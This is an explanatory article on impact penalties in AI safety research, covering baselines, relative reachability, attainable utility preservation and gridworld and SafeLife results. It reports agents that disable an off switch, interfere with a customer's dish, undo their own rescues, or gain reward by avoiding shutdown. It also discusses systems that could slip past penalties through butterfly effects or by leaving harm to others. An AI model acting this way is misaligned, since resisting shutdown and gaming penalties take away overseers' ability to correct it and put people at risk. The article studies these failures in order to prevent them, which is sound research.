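# Critiques of impact measures as an AI safety strategy

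## What an impact penalty is and what it was meant to do

An impact measure is a number that represents how far an AI system's behaviour moves the world from a comparison case. An impact penalty multiplies that number by a strength the designer sets and subtracts the result from the reward the system earns for its task. Researchers developed most of these penalties between 2015 and 2020, hoping to prevent unintended damage without listing every kind in advance. Most of the work is in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system (an "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

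*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a standard example, in which a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot earns reward only for moving the box, so if the quickest way runs through the vase, it will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the system causes and that its designer did not ask for. Side effects can also be neutral or even welcome.

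A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can subtract reward for breaking it. But Amodei and colleagues point out that the same robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify every such disruption. If the reward includes no penalty for damaging the walls, the robot gets more reward by damaging them whenever that helps even slightly with the task.

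Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the difficulty by splitting the reward in two. The task reward scores the job itself, and the environment reward scores how the system behaves in its surroundings, whatever its job. Designers build a system for a particular job, so they can anticipate most of what matters to the task reward. The environment reward has to cover everything else that might happen, which Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, call "the much larger space of what not to do". Both papers connect this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research, which is that a description of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes. The specified reward, the score the designer writes down, usually captures the task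 fairly well but leaves out much of the rest.

Penalising change looked like an easy substitute for an environment reward that designers could not write out, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. Shah and colleagues imagine a household robot that starts work in a room where Alice has been walking about. The vases are intact, and since relatively few ways of crossing the room would have left them unbroken, the robot can infer that Alice cares about vases. If the present state of the world reflects human wishes to this degree, a random change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it, so a designer can approximate the environment reward by discouraging large changes. Lindner and colleagues call this a coarse approximation.

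Another argument for an impact penalty does not assume that the world is in good order. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats reward design as a repeated game in which the designer writes a reward, watches the system make mistakes, and corrects the reward. This works only while the mistakes are reversible. If a factory robot has already smashed expensive equipment, correcting its reward will not undo the damage. On this view, the penalty keeps options open until the designer gets the reward right.

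### The general formula

Lindner works at ETH Zurich, Matoba at the Idiap research institute and EPFL, and Meulemans at the Institute of Neuroinformatics of the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich. Their paper is a critical survey. They call the penalty an impact regularizer, and they give a formula that covers most of the earlier proposals:

reward = specified reward − λ × d(current state, baseline state)

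A state here is a description of the world at one moment. The baseline is the state used for comparison, such as the world as it would be if the robot had stood still. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty strength λ (lambda) is zero or more and sets how much reward the system must gain to justify one unit of impact.

Suppose that the direct route across the room earns 10 but breaks the vase, which counts as a deviation of 5. A detour takes longer, earns 9 and breaks nothing. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, so the robot takes the direct route. At λ = 1 the direct route scores 10 − 5 = 5 and the detour still scores 9, so the robot takes the detour. The switch comes at λ = 0.2, where both routes score 9. The penalty changes the robot's choice even though the specified reward has no term for vases. But someone still had to set the deviation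 at 5 and choose to compare the outcome with a room in which the vase stays whole.

Some tasks can't be done without breaking something. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, contrasts the vase with the eggs in an omelette. A robot can walk round a vase, but it has to break eggs to cook an omelette. A penalty can allow for this, because a large enough reward outweighs it. If the omelette earns a reward of 50 and the broken eggs count as a deviation of 5, then at λ = 1 cooking scores 45 and standing idle scores 0. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty to a hard constraint for this reason. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid the omelette, however large the reward.

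The formula leaves the baseline, the deviation measure and λ open, and Lindner and colleagues discuss them in that order before turning to possible remedies. Doing nothing is a dangerous baseline for a car on a motorway, a deviation measure may penalise good changes as well as bad ones, and a badly set λ leads the system either to cause damage or to do too little. They consider only side effects that come from the reward, which would remain even if the system found the best possible behaviour for that reward, and not accidents during learning, which are a separate problem.

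### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

Two deviation measures dominate the literature. Krakovna and colleagues, at DeepMind, based theirs on the intuition that the worst changes are those no one can undo. A simple version would set the penalty by how hard it is to return to the baseline state. But any irreversible act already brings the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. Once a robot has cracked an egg for an omelette, further destruction adds no penalty, which Krakovna calls a "what the hell effect".

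Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the world could be in. The reachability of state s from state x, written Reach(x → s), is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any way of behaving can achieve. N is the number of steps needed to get from x to s, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1. A state the agent already occupies has reachability 1, and a state it can never reach has 0. With γ below 1, distant states score less than near ones; with γ = 1, all that matters is whether the agent can get there at all. The deviation is then:

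relative reachability = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max( Reach(baseline → s) − Reach(current → s), 0 )

The deviation is the average, over all |S| possible states, of how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, with states that have become easier to reach counted as zero. For example, if the robot can be on the left or the right of the room and the vase can be whole or broken, there are four states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all four. Breaking it makes the two whole-vase states permanently unreachable, so with γ = 1 the deviation is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. If the robot walks round the vase instead, the deviation is 0 because all four states remain reachable.

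Krakovna and colleagues tested the idea in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one of them, a box blocks the way to the goal. The short route pushes the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a longer route pushes it sideways to a place where the agent can still move it. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. The simple return-to-baseline measure therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short route. Relative reachability penalized the push into the corner more, because it cuts off more states, and the agent took the longer route.

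Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Alexander Turner developed as a graduate student at Oregon State University, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, each a reward function that the system is not actually pursuing. Qᵢ(s, a) stands for the most reward, with later reward discounted, that the system could collect for goal i if it took action a in state s and pursued that goal from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues define:

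penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

AUP reward(s, a) = specified reward(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The penalty adds up how much the action changes the system's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The divisor puts that sum on a common scale, since the size of the auxiliary rewards is arbitrary. This divisor requires the auxiliary rewards to be positive. The designer can instead divide by the penalty for some mild action.

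The auxiliary goals don't have to include anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random and found that as few as five were enough in their gridworlds. Their explanation is that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. For example, breaking a machine makes it harder to produce anything that machine could have made, including the product the designer wanted. This explanation was an intuition, and Turner said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that he had no formal account of the link when they published it.

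Both measures are weighted sums of differences in value between the baseline and the current state. Apart from what they value, they differ in how they treat the sign of a difference. Relative reachability counts only lost options, while AUP takes the absolute value and so charges for gained ability as well. (Lindner and colleagues describe AUP in prose as penalising reductions in ability, but the formula they give has the absolute value.)

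Penalizing a system for becoming more able can discourage it from resisting shutdown. Suppose that designers are about to switch an agent off to correct it. If it does nothing, its ability to pursue some auxiliary goal drops to 0; if it disables the switch, that ability stays at 8. A measure that counts only losses relative to inaction gives max(0 − 8, 0) = 0, so the agent receives no penalty for disabling the switch. A measure that uses the absolute difference gives a penalty of 8. Krakovna and colleagues observed this effect in a gridworld with an off switch. With inaction as the baseline, agents trained with the loss-only version of either measure disabled the switch, while agents penalized for change in either direction left it alone. They also noted that penalizing gains can obstruct desirable changes more than penalizing losses does.

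The same reasoning applies to power in general. Money or control over other people's machines would help with almost any goal, so acquiring either raises many of the Q-values at once and brings a large AUP penalty. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) consider it an added benefit that the method gives an agent reason not to amass power or improve itself.

### Where the proposals came from

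The idea is older than these formulas. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed side effects among five practical safety problems, crediting earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents." They sketched a penalty on change, or a limited "budget" of impact, and suggested that a system might learn such a penalty across many tasks, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

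Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) considered much more powerful systems in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, whose title page is dated 2015. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could achieve it by shutting down the internet. Designers can add prohibitions to the goal, but the list has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead proposed giving the AI the utility U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the penalty's strength. This has the same form as the later formula. They capped u but not R, so that no success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

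One of Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestions for R was to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. R would be the largest difference that switching the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An attempt to take control of the world would almost certainly change some of those variables. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledged that this approach was a compromise. They wanted "a low negative impact", but no one can define the negative impacts ahead of time, so they penalised impact of every kind.

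Relative reachability followed in June 2018 and AUP later that year. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended AUP from small gridworlds to large random environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die by simple rules. A single random auxiliary goal was enough for the agent to complete its tasks there and avoid many side effects. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner asked whether people could build capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power even if the wider alignment problem stays unsolved. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and replaces its fixed λ with one that the method adjusts as the system runs.

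### What the penalties were supposed to achieve

In the AXRP interview, Turner separated two hopes for this research. The modest, practical one is that a robot working among breakable things will do its job without breaking them. The ambitious one is that a very capable AI might do something useful while leaving the world mostly as it was, even if nobody can write down an objective that captures every nuance of what people want. Naiff and Goel state the underlying assumption that low impact is an easier target than the full range of human values. Turner had grown less optimistic about the ambitious hope by 2021.

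Critics mostly share the aim of impact penalties. Rohin Shah, one of the most persistent critics, is the lead author of the paper with Alice and the vases. He and his co-authors agree that acting is more likely than doing nothing to ruin a state that people have arranged to their liking. But they object to penalizing irreversible change, because the penalty applies to changes people want as well as harmful ones. They would rather have the system infer which effects people care about.

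In April 2019 Turner invited such objections on the forum LessWrong, under the title *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*. He distinguished two grounds for doubt, that researchers may never find a sound measure and that even a sound one might not help much. In reply, Krakovna set a fairly low bar for success. She argued that a measure may draw on human values as long as it is easier to design than a system that learns those values in general.

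## Choosing what to compare the world with

The baseline determines which changes the agent is penalized for. Designers have mostly chosen among three. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began work. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing from the present step on, given everything it has already done. The starting state and the inaction baseline are the same in a room where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, but they differ once people, wind or machinery also change things.

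### The starting state and interference

The starting state is the simplest baseline because it needs no prediction of what would have happened otherwise. But the agent is then penalized for every change, including those it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld to show this, a sushi restaurant with a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. If the dish on the belt reaches the end, a hungry customer eats it. No one can bring back an eaten dish, so the meal counts as a lasting departure from the starting state. The agent avoids that penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Its reward comes from reaching a goal square, and removing the dish on the way adds no steps, so even a tiny penalty is enough to make the agent remove it.

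This behaviour is called interference, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give it a formal definition. Let π′ be a default way of behaving, such as doing nothing. Let W(π) be the total that the agent collects from the side-effects term alone, with later amounts discounted, if it behaves according to π and the task pays nothing. An interference incentive exists if

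W(π) > W(π′) for some π.

With no task to do, the agent has no good reason to depart from the default. If departing still increases its reward, the side-effects term must be the cause.

The agents in that paper earn a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable, which resembles relative reachability. The smallest example has two states. By default the world passes from the first to the second and can't go back, but the agent can block the passage. With a discount factor of 0.99, blocking earns the agent more reward unless future tasks are at least a hundred times as likely to require the second state as the first. In the sushi restaurant, an agent that earned this bonus took the dish in every episode when it had no baseline, and in none when the baseline was doing nothing.

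### Inaction and offsetting

The inaction baseline removes the reason to take the sushi, because the customer eats it whether or not the agent is there. Krakovna and colleagues proved that their bonus, combined with this baseline, creates no interference incentive in a world without chance. Chance makes the comparison harder. Suppose a person walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone that one time, and should not break the vase the other nine. It therefore has to compare the room with what would have happened on that particular occasion, rather than with an average over all ten. The researchers don't know how to do that outside a simulator.

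A more serious problem is offsetting, in which the agent undoes the results of its own earlier actions to bring the world back towards the baseline. In Krakovna and colleagues' example, the agent's task is to take a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Suppose the rescue gives a reward of 10, an intact vase differs from the inaction baseline by 3, and λ = 1, with the penalty applied once at the end. If the agent keeps the vase safe, it scores 10 − 3 = 7. If it collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, the vase breaks just as it would have without the agent, so the deviation is 0 and the agent scores 10.

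Lindner and colleagues trace this to the way designers write rewards. A designer usually rewards an event that signals success, here the vase leaving the belt. The purpose of the task is to keep the vase whole, which is a consequence of that event. For most tasks, designers cannot list and reward every such consequence, so the agent gets no reward for these consequences but is still penalized for them.

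Naiff and Goel point out that the inaction baseline pushes the agent to undo its past changes regardless of the damage this causes. The risk of harm grows with time, since other people may have made decisions that depend on those changes.

### Stepwise inaction

The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes each action only once, when the agent takes it, which removes the incentive to offset. In the vase example, taking the vase off the belt incurs a penalty of 3, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing at that step. The agent's score is then 10 − 3 = 7. From then on the safe vase is part of the baseline, so leaving it alone adds no penalty and the score stays at 7. Putting it back adds another penalty of 3, because the vase would otherwise have stayed whole, and the score falls to 4.

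That second charge requires a forecast. At the moment the agent puts the vase back, it is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the new baseline. An agent could drop a vase from a high-rise building and pay nothing for the same reason. The usual answer is an inaction rollout, a simulation of what follows if the agent does nothing more. The designer runs one rollout from the state after the action and another from the state without it, then compares them. Turner and colleagues compared the two at a single later moment, which misses any effect that comes after it. Krakovna and colleagues instead gave each state a rollout value:

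RV(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state k steps after s if the agent stays idle, and V is the quantity that the deviation measure compares, such as the reachability of some state. Every later step counts, but more distant steps count less.

Designers still use this baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that the agent is never penalized for staying idle or more than once for the same action.

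### How the baselines did in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with relative reachability, with attainable utility, and with the simple measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 runs. A score hidden from the agent was 1 if it did the task the way the designer wanted and 0 if it showed the bad behaviour that the world was built to expose. For each penalty, they tried eight strengths between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. The table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility.

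| Test | Desired behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leave the customer's dish alone | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Vase | Rescue the vase and leave it off the belt | Pass | Fail in most versions | Pass |
| Box | Push the box where it can still move | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Off switch | Leave the switch alone | Pass | Pass only if gains in ability also count | No result |

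The failures in the first two rows are strong evidence because every penalty was set to the strength that gave it the best hidden score. The penalties caused these failures, since agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, while the failing agents scored 0.

The starting-state baseline passes the vase test and fails the sushi test because in both it rewards the agent for stopping an object from reaching the end of the belt. People want the agent to stop the vase but not the dish, and the baseline doesn't distinguish between them.

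Some versions of the inaction baseline did not lead to offsetting. With γ = 1 and only losses counted, relative reachability gave no penalty for taking the vase off the belt, since the agent could always put it back, so there was nothing to offset. Attainable utility with only losses counted avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers attributed to incomplete training.

*Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarizes both studies, reports that separate experiments for the AUP paper gave similar results. The two studies disagreed only when the starting state was the baseline in the off-switch world.

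Stepwise inaction passed all three tests that have results. But none of those tests includes a case where the agent should undo something it has done.

### Offsetting that people want

Krakovna and colleagues gave such a case in 2020. An agent has to open the front door of a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Suppose reaching the shop earns a reward of 10, the broken vase counts as a deviation of 3, and the time spent closing the door reduces the reward by 1, again with λ = 1.

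Under stepwise inaction, the agent receives a penalty of 3 as soon as it opens the door, because in the rollout from that moment the door stays open and the vase breaks. The penalty applies whether or not the agent closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no penalty. Leaving the door open scores 10 − 3 = 7 and closing it scores 10 − 3 − 1 = 6. If the deviation measure also penalises improvements on the default, closing the door adds a further penalty of 3. Under the inaction baseline, leaving the door open still scores 7, but closing it scores 10 − 1 = 9.

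*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna posted on LessWrong under the name Vika, gives an example with higher stakes. An agent drives a car along a straight road, and once it has accelerated, the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. After that, hitting the pedestrian is the default and brings no further penalty, while braking would probably bring one. Stepwise inaction removes offsetting by penalizing each effect once, in advance, but this also removes any reason to prevent harm that the agent has already set in motion.

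Whether people want an effect undone depends on its relation to the task. The purpose of the rescue is to keep the vase safe, so the agent should not undo it. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should close it afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues propose returning to the inaction baseline, which allows both kinds of offsetting, and using the task reward to prevent the unwanted kind. The designer would reward every state in which the task is done, instead of the moment of completion. If the agent earns its 10 only when the vase ends up safe, keeping it safe scores 7 and putting it back scores 0. They argue that this adds little work for the designer, since specifying the task already includes saying what counts as finishing it.

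Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its task may also be large enough to outweigh other harm. If one way of keeping the vase safe causes further damage worth 5, it still scores 10 − 3 − 5 = 2, which beats giving the vase up.
- Many tasks have no final state in which they are done. The agent earns reward bit by bit as it works.
- An agent that goes on earning after it has finished has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. At 1 point for each step with the vase intact, an agent that people switch off after 5 steps earns 5, and one that stays on for 20 earns 20.

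For designers who cannot change the reward in this way, Krakovna's post suggests restarting the inaction baseline from the current state whenever the agent receives a task reward. After the rescue, the safe vase becomes the default, so the agent has no reason to put it back. In the door case, the agent gets no reward until it reaches the shop, so it still has a reason to close the door. This version avoids the shutdown problem because it gives no reward after completion. However, it requires rewards to be rare and to come only for real success. If the agent were rewarded at every step, the baseline would also restart at every step and become stepwise inaction again.

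Lindner and colleagues suggest using cause and effect to separate the two kinds of offsetting. A designer could use a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others, to find everything that reaching the goal causes. The agent would have to leave those effects alone but could undo anything else. Taking the vase off the belt causes it to survive, so the agent may not reverse that. Arriving at the shop does not cause the vase at home to break, so the agent may close the door.

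The proposal requires a causal graph of the agent and its surroundings, and a task with a definite goal state. It is an open question how to extend the proposal to tasks that earn reward along the way. The graph also doesn't show whether anyone wants a given consequence. If the agent's arrival at the shop set off an alarm, the rule would stop the agent from switching the alarm off.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

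Two of the three baselines assume that doing nothing is a sensible standard. That holds for a cleaning robot, but a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. The stepwise inaction baseline has this problem at every step. Krakovna and colleagues observed in 2018 that on a winding road the default is always a crash, so an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over from a human driver while the car is moving.

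Rollouts add another distortion because they predict the effects of each action as if the agent would never act again. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but can't plan its landing within the rollout, so the impact measure penalizes it for a fall it would have avoided. They suggest simulating what the agent intends to do next.

Researchers disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent safe behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues hold that it should represent what happens by default, even if that is bad, so that the agent isn't penalised for outcomes it did not cause. The car example is difficult for their view, because an agent that has taken the wheel and then does nothing has caused the crash. Armstrong and Levinstein's older definition, in which the AI was never switched on, would avoid this problem, since the human would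 still be driving. But Krakovna and colleagues note that this baseline is hard to express as a course of action when the agent has no ready-made "do nothing" option.

A designer could replace inaction with something safer, such as following the road. Krakovna and colleagues found this hard to define without reference to a particular task. Lindner and colleagues warn that having experts write a safe policy takes time and isn't always possible, and they consider the problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea that Kosoy proposed in 2021, for systems that can hand any decision to a human. The reference is the expected result of handing every decision to the human, but it is used to judge performance, not impact.

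Recent work still leaves people to choose the comparison. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines harm relative to a reference action, which the designer either names in advance or takes from a baseline policy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the risks of AI agents' actions, requires that a contract fix the do-nothing action beforehand. Otherwise an operator could wait for the price and then pick whichever do-nothing action made it lowest.

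### Effects that pass through other people

Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing does not fully settle who caused what, because people respond to what an agent does. Suppose an agent moves a vase to one side of a room, and a person who can now reach it decides to break it. The vase would have survived if the agent had done nothing, but the person chose to break it.

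Before he developed AUP, Turner described a dilemma about which effects to penalize. If the agent is penalized for everything that would not have happened without it, that includes the decisions it leads people to make, so it has a reason to restrain people to keep them from causing changes. Turner called this clinginess. If the agent is penalized only for its own part, other people stay free, but it can escape the penalty by leaving the damage to them, which he called scapegoating. He came to doubt that any concise rule could avoid both problems without a judgement about which kinds of influence over people are acceptable.

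AUP penalizes changes in the agent's own abilities rather than effects on the world, so it doesn't require deciding who broke each vase. But Naiff and Goel caution that this penalty may miss what other systems do on the agent's behalf.

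## Deciding which changes count

Even with a baseline chosen, a deviation measure can't usefully count every difference from it. Armstrong and Levinstein call this the fundamental challenge of the low-impact approach, because whatever an AI does or fails to do changes where particles end up, and the differences grow with time. A robot that walks round a vase still stirs the air. If every displaced particle counted, walking round the vase and knocking it over would both have enormous deviations, and the broken vase would hardly affect the comparison.

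The designer therefore has to decide which differences to ignore. Critics argue that nobody can do this well without drawing on what people value. If they are right, a useful measure cannot be value-neutral (free of any information about what people want), and the penalty loses much of its appeal as a substitute for specifying what people want.

### Ignoring the small things

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing worlds by billions of varied facts. Two worlds count as the same if all these facts match, so the designer can ignore fine detail such as the position of a single atom. The facts need not be things people care about, but the designer has to choose them carefully. For example, the list can't include the AI's own electricity use, because switching the AI on changes it.

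Armstrong later gave an example in which ignoring small-scale detail is not enough. Naiff and Goel call it the orbit imbalance problem. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will significantly shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. A measure that tracks only large objects will still include planets. If it measures deviation by the amount of mass moved, the orbital shift outweighs everything else, because the Earth has more than ten trillion times the mass of all the people on it. Killing everyone would add almost nothing to the total, so the AI would gain by doing so if that helped keep the orbits in balance. People care about the deaths and not the orbits, but no physical quantity ranks the two events that way. Naiff and Goel conclude that a measure of impact must take some account of what matters to people.

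### Toxic waste and captured carbon

The same difficulty arises with more ordinary changes. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and earns reward for output. The designer penalizes the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant. Various reactions could make the product, each producing different waste, and the designer does not know them all.

Suppose that two reactions each yield 100. One releases 10 kg of toxic waste and the other releases 40 kg of harmless gas. Their scores are:

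toxic reaction = 100 − 10λ

harmless reaction = 100 − 40λ

At λ = 1 the scores are 90 and 60, so the AI chooses the toxic reaction. The toxic reaction leads by 30λ, so no positive λ makes the AI prefer the harmless one. Once λ exceeds 10, both scores are below 0 and the AI leaves the plant idle.

Weighting the waste would solve this. If each kilogram of toxic waste counts as 5 and each kilogram of harmless gas as 0, the scores at λ = 1 become 50 and 100. But the weights are a judgement about what is harmful, and the designer can only set them for substances he or she thinks of beforehand. A defender could object that mass is an unusually crude measure. Lindner and colleagues reply that AUP lets a designer build values into its auxiliary goals. Those goals would have to represent the designer's values well in every situation, and writing a reward that does so is the original problem.

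A penalty can also discourage good side effects. Lindner and colleagues suppose that the AI finds a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost while working. If it captures 20 kg, and the measure counts any departure from the idle plant, the AI loses 20 points at λ = 1 and gains nothing, so it leaves the carbon dioxide in the air. They concede that very good surprises may be unlikely. They also suggest that a high impact score could prompt the system to ask its designer for feedback, instead of automatically reducing the reward. The designer could then approve the carbon capture, but this relies on the designer, rather than the measure, to judge which effects are good.

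### Butterfly effects

Daniel Filan raised a further problem in 2019, in reply to Turner's request for objections. A computer that does anything important gives off heat, which moves the air and eventually changes the weather. People also wait for its results or travel at different times because of the computer, so they meet different people and have different children. These are butterfly effects, large results of tiny causes. Filan thought that a working measure would need a picture of the world very close to the one people use when they judge what matters. Supplying that picture might take as much human input as teaching a system human values, in which case designers could teach the values instead and drop the penalty. He described this as an impression, not a firm belief.

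Leaving fine detail out of a description of the world does not remove butterfly effects, since any reasonable description includes which people exist. Krakovna described the resulting dilemma in her own answer. If butterfly effects count, taking a different route to work may change who is born, and no action has a low impact. People avoid this conclusion by holding one another responsible only for effects that are easy to predict. A designer could likewise exempt butterfly effects, but a capable system might then use a chain of tiny causes to get what it wants without penalty. The easiest solution Krakovna could see was to limit how well the system models the effects of its actions, which would also make it less useful.

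Armstrong and Levinstein had illustrated the problem with an election. An AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and partly for that reason the voter chooses Alice, who beats Bob by one vote. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to call this a high impact, because many trivial things could have changed the result of such a close election. They therefore compare probabilities estimated in advance. Suppose that Alice has a 50% chance of winning if the AI stays off. An AI that can't foresee how breakfast affects the vote will still put her chance at 50% if it serves apricots, so the measured impact is 0. An AI that understands the voter perfectly knows that apricots elect Alice and biscuits elect Bob. It puts her chance at 100% or 0%, so either breakfast has an impact of 0.5, and the AI can avoid the penalty only by not making breakfast.

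Lindner and colleagues call this pull towards doing nothing an inaction incentive. It is strongest where the world is sensitive to ordinary actions such as moving. Sensitivity to rare actions, such as firing a weapon, matters less because penalizing them hardly interferes with normal work. The designer can lower λ until the system starts to act, but this also weakens the penalty for real harm, since the measure does not distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. Better prediction makes the problem worse because the system can foresee more of the consequences of each action, but a system that predicts badly will fail to foresee the damage it should avoid.

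Lindner and colleagues return to probabilities as a possible remedy. Existing penalties mostly compare the actual history to a single alternative, and in a chaotic world the two will differ whatever the system does. They propose comparing p(s | A), the probability of state s given the system's actions A, with p(s | B), its probability given the baseline's actions B. They would average both over every disturbance that does not come from the system.

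Suppose a robot crosses a field. In one pair of simulated histories, it rains the next day if the robot moves and stays dry if it does not. But over 1,000 pairs with slightly different winds, it rains in about 300 cases either way, so the average difference is near 0. If the robot opens a dam instead, the valley floods in almost every history, compared with almost none under the baseline, so the average difference is near 1.

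Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version of this idea in 2021. It would remove accidental butterfly effects from the penalty, but Krakovna's worry about deliberate ones would remain. A robot that knew the actual wind could choose the step that brings rain, and averaging over all possible winds would hide what it had done. The comparison also does not distinguish bad shifts in probability from good ones.

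### Ability instead of the state of the world

Turner replies that these objections rest on a mistaken idea of impact. In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019), posted on LessWrong under the name TurnTrout, he argues that impact is a change in how well someone can get what they want, and not primarily a change in the world. For example, jumbling stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the universe enormously without affecting anyone's prospects.

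Turner used a similar case to separate attainable utility preservation (AUP) from relative reachability, which counts the states that have become harder to reach. He compared two events: a vast and permanently inaccessible shell of the universe rotates 180 degrees, or the Earth is ruined except for what one person needs to survive. For that person, relative reachability gives the rotation the maximum penalty, because every state that was reachable before had the shell in its old position. AUP treats the ruin of the Earth as the larger impact, which agrees with common sense. Turner's account also handles the planetary orbits, since a shift a billion years away has little effect on what people can achieve now, while death leaves them unable to achieve anything.

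The account works so well because it refers to what people want. AUP lacks that information, so it uses the system's own ability to pursue auxiliary goals as a stand-in. Shah drew this distinction in the 2019 debate, and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about training neural networks to care for others, also notes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. A change that harms people often reduces the system's options too, as when a robot breaks a machine that both it and its owner could have used. But a change can also harm people and leave the system's options intact.

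Krakovna's greatest concern was that random auxiliary goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules and other things nobody cares about. Turner asked whether this also applied to a single goal of survival, worth 1 while the system is switched on and 0 otherwise, and she agreed that it did not. Filan responded that choosing the goals amounts to choosing a picture of the world. If that picture differs too much from the human one, the penalty will either block every useful action or miss the harm.

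Krakovna thought, though, that measures that preserve abilities handle chaos better than measures that preserve states. No agent can return a chaotic world to an earlier state, even by doing nothing. But breaking a vase still makes it harder to satisfy a goal that rewards vases, whatever else has changed. She proposed testing the measures in worlds larger than gridworlds, such as Atari games, to find out whether her concerns were fatal.

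### The SafeLife experiments

The main evidence of this kind comes from *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), which describes a game based on Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive when exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies unless two or three are, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward by creating cells in marked places or by removing red cells. The reward ignores the green patterns that also lie around the board. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing, so 0 is perfect.

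Wainwright and Eckersley compare averages over 1,000 states with and without the agent so that they can grade agents fairly on boards that involve chance. This method resembles the comparison of probabilities that Lindner and colleagues later proposed, but it requires a full simulation, and Wainwright and Eckersley intended it only for testing. They warned that training on the same score would be a kind of cheating, since the agent has to avoid side effects without being told which ones the test counts.

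In their 2020 SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues generated AUP's single auxiliary goal automatically instead of designing it by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the board into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. Over the next million steps the agent learned to pursue this reward, and in the remaining steps it learned its real task with the AUP penalty in place. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by the same learning method, PPO, with no penalty. The last column describes an agent penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state.

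| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | AUP's reward against the unpenalized agent's | Agent penalized for changed cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells on an easy, static board | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells on a static board | About 75% | About the same | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
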